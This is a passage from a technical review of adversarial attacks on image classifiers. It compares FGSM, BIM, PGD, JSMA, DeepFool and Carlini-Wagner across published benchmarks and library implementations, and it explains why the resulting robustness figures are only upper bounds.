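The L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that changes most, which makes it hard to minimise by gradient descent. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, gradient descent shrinks the first change while the second grows past it, and then the reverse happens. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack avoids this by penalising every pixel for the amount by which its change exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

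The table gives the average L∞ distance of successful attacks, with pixels from 0 to 1, and the success rate in brackets.

| Dataset and target | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.22 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.13 (100%) |
| MNIST, random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| MNIST, hardest | none (0%) | 0.26 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) |
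| CIFAR-10, random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| ImageNet, random | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| ImageNet, least likely | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

FGSM is a poor targeted attack. For most random targets, no ε worked on MNIST or ImageNet. The averages exclude these failures, so they make FGSM look better than it is.

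BIM comes much closer to Carlini and Wagner's optimiser. On the two small datasets, BIM's perturbations were at most about a fifth larger, and Carlini and Wagner report that their attack took about ten times as long. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, BIM's perturbations were smaller, which contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse than earlier ones. BIM did much worse only on ImageNet, where it needed three times the distance to reach the least likely class.

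The tie on ImageNet for untargeted attacks is weak evidence that the attacks perform equally well, because a distance of 0.004 is one brightness level, the smallest change an 8-bit image allows. The result also seems to conflict with the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, in which FGSM left about a third of images correctly classified at each fixed ε. Searching for ε separately on every image probably explains part of the difference, because it gives FGSM many attempts and avoids steps that are too long.

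### What fixed settings can hide

Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, compared FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on five ordinary networks and three datasets. DeepFool treats the class boundaries near an image as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. Zarras ran each attack with the same settings on every network, using the Python library Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and averaged the results over five runs.

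The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each MNIST network lost.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92% | 68 | 33 | 91 | 11 |
| LeNet | 91% | 11 | 1 | 93 | 6 |
| Simple convolutional | 96% | 84 | 86 | 72 | 86 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% | 8 | 3 | 96 | 17 |
| VGG11 | 96% | 4 | 15 | 93 | 2 |

Across all three datasets, FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD in six of the 15 combinations. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign that an iterated attack is failing. These networks have no defence, so the most likely cause is unsuitable PGD settings. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced LeNet's accuracy by only 6 points, although it has no perturbation limit and succeeded on every image in their own tests. It probably ran for too few iterations.

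Zarras attributes much of the variation to architecture, for example crediting VGG11's depth for its resistance to FGSM. But VGG11 lost 93 points to DeepFool, so adversarial examples existed for nearly every image. Zarras acknowledges that fixed settings may have weakened some attacks. Some of the apparent resistance is also meaningless. MobileNetV2 lost only 3 points to FGSM on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy before the attack was just 18%.

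DeepFool looks strongest in the table partly because nothing limits how much it can change an image. Zarras notes that its perturbations were easier to see than those of the other attacks.

### Attacks as interchangeable parts

If settings can reverse the ranking of two attacks, comparing individual design choices may be more useful than comparing named methods. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) splits attacks into six parts and tests every combination.

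| Part | Options | BIM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, difference of logits ratio, or none | Cross-entropy | None |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none | None | JSMA's |
| Distance | L0, L2 or L∞ | L∞ | L0 |
| Random start | On or off | Off | Off |
| Change of variables | On or off | Off | Off |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, Adam, or one of two from AutoAttack | Plain | Plain |

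Without a loss function, the attack differentiates the true class's logit directly. The change of variables expresses each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, and the attack adjusts w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature.

The options combine to give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight of these were already known, including BIM, PGD and JSMA. PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, and JSMA differs from BIM in its loss, saliency map and distance. Unlike the 2015 attack, this version of JSMA has no target class, determines the direction of change automatically and selects one feature at a time instead of a pair.

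Sheatsley and colleagues ran the attacks on seven datasets, four of them from computer security. On MNIST, they compared the distances needed to bring accuracy below 1%. BIM needed an L∞ distance of 0.28, and PGD, which adds a random start to BIM, needed almost the same distance, 0.29. The best of the 192 L∞ attacks needed 0.22. JSMA had to change 17% of the features, while the best L0 attack changed 10%.

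The main comparison covers a range of distances. The lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each distance forms a curve that no single attack can beat. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and this one, so a smaller area is better. Some versions of the test also added computing time to the distance, and no attack was best throughout.

They then tested 1,690 statements of the form "this option is better than that one under this condition", and about 90% were statistically significant. The table shows how often the most successful option for each part won.

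| Option | Significant comparisons won |
|---|---|
| No change of variables | 86 of 86 |
| L∞ step | 163 of 205 |
| No saliency map | 131 of 187 |
| Random start | 51 of 83 |
| Adam | about half of 503 |
| No loss function | 224 of 472 |

The change of variables gives the clearest result. The optimiser and loss rows compare more than two options, so winning about half the comparisons is fairly good. These counts don't show how much each choice matters, because with so many paired attacks even a small advantage can be statistically significant.

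The evidence on JSMA's saliency map is mixed. Sheatsley and colleagues say that the map made JSMA less effective on MNIST, where using DeepFool's map or no map was almost always better. Later they recommend JSMA's map over DeepFool's for L0 attacks on the same dataset. The first claim is based on the distance needed to bring accuracy below 1% and the second on the area between curves, so the different measures may explain the conflict. A random start is a bad choice for L0 attacks because it immediately uses up most of the limit on changed features.

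Rankings also changed from one network to another. The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy beat the difference of logits ratio in 96% of comparisons. Croce and Hein found the opposite on average over 43 robust networks, but they measured accuracy at fixed limits and included defences that mask gradients. Sheatsley and colleagues trained their network with PGD on cross-entropy, and they think that an attack works best when it uses the same loss as training.

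### Giving every attack the same number of queries

An iterated attack can look better simply because it has more computing time. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Counting steps alone would be less fair, because some attacks restart or tune themselves and use several passes per step.

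Their software wraps the network and counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found, which helps attacks that return only their last image.

FGSM, BIM and PGD need a fixed ε, so Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest ε that works. For L∞ attacks, the search starts at 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one value that fails and one that works, it narrows the gap between them.

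The score uses the area under the curve of accuracy against ε:

score = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best combination)

The accuracy without an attack is ρ. The best combination takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, and ε₀ is the distance at which this combination brings accuracy to zero. With ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, the rectangle has an area of 0.09. If the attack's area is 0.05 and the best combination's is 0.04, the score is (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.09 − 0.04) = 0.04/0.05, or 80%.

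In L∞ attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, the best version of BIM scored 94.6% on average, compared with 97.6% for targeted Auto-PGD and 62.9% for FGSM. On four ImageNet networks, BIM scored 98%. BIM is therefore still a strong attack when it has about a thousand steps and a search for ε, though it scored only 83.5% on the one CIFAR-10 network whose defence hides gradients. FGSM used only about 60 of its 2,000 passes because it stops once it has found a suitable ε. Cinà and colleagues include JSMA in their list of attacks but report no score for it.

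DeepFool was among the worst L2 attacks; its better implementation averaged 40.6%. It caused the largest accuracy losses on MNIST in the study by Zarras, but this comparison took the size of the perturbation into account.

The benchmark also has flaws. One version of Auto-PGD scored 66% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network after one forward pass and no backward pass, although an attack that finds nothing should score zero. Scores for attacks that rarely succeeded therefore call for caution. This concern applies less to FGSM and BIM, which succeeded on nearly every image.

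### One name, several programs

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, using each library's default settings. On each CIFAR-10 network, the FGSM implementations in CleverHans, Torchattacks, Foolbox, DeepRobust and ART had the same L∞ score. FGSM has few settings besides ε, which the benchmark set. The table shows the L∞ scores for PGD, in percent.

| CIFAR-10 network | AdvLib | Foolbox | Torchattacks | DeepRobust | ART |
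|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.9 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Certified defence | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Defence that hides gradients | 81.9 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 95.9 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 96.8 |

No library was best in every test. ART's PGD was the weakest on the undefended network and the strongest against the defence that hides gradients. The libraries differed far more on BIM under L2, where Foolbox's version scored 97.4% on the undefended network and ART's scored 34.2%. Cinà and colleagues do not explain this gap, but it seems too large to result from tuning.

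Default settings explain some of the differences between implementations of Auto-PGD. ART restarts the attack five times by default and the original code runs it once, so when the total number of passes is fixed, ART has fewer left for finding a small perturbation. In ImageNet tests under L∞, AdvLib's version, which uses the difference of logits ratio by default, scored 97%, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%.

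Running times also depend on the software. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, BIM in Foolbox took 692 seconds and PGD in AdvLib took 261, though both used about the same number of passes. Only AdvLib can use a different ε for each image in a batch. When the attacks processed one image at a time, both took about 10 seconds.

Step sizes can make two versions of BIM very different. In MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks*, the default is five steps of 0.1 with ε = 0.3, for data scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel reaches its limit after three steps, which leaves two for corrections. Kurakin and colleagues' rule would give about 80 steps of one brightness level for the same ε. MindSpore's default ε is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so it suits MNIST much better than colour photographs.

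The ε a user enters may not be the limit the attack finally uses. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents an older version of the library, describes iterated attacks that can search over ε and the step size together, starting from the entered ε. A separate option starts the attack from a random point, which would turn BIM into PGD.

An FGSM program can use either the true label or the predicted one. The choice affects only images that the network already misclassifies, which are about 22% of images for an ImageNet network with 78% accuracy.

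JSMA varies the most between implementations. The original attack scores pairs of pixels using logits, some later tests use probabilities, and Sheatsley and colleagues score single features without a target. Carlini and Wagner tested both logits and probabilities, using a modified version of CleverHans that ran 50 times faster with the same accuracy, and found that neither was consistently better. Libraries and papers also differ in whether they count a colour pixel as one feature or three. A result labelled only "JSMA" is therefore hard to reproduce or compare.

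### Choosing a method and reading its result

FGSM suits quick checks and generating many training examples, as long as the trained network is then tested with an iterative attack. BIM suits white-box tests under an L∞ limit, though running PGD from several starting points makes the test more reliable. JSMA suits inputs with few features, such as sensor readings or network records, when an attacker can change only some of those features. On images, newer sparse attacks change far fewer pixels than JSMA does.

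Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can give only an upper bound on robustness. A success with FGSM, BIM or JSMA proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but a closer one may exist too, and a failure doesn't prove that none exists. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test with random targets, BIM's average distance of 0.19 would have made the network look more robust than their own attack's 0.16 did. FGSM failed on 58% of the same targets, although an adversarial example existed for every one. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, which none of the three methods can provide.
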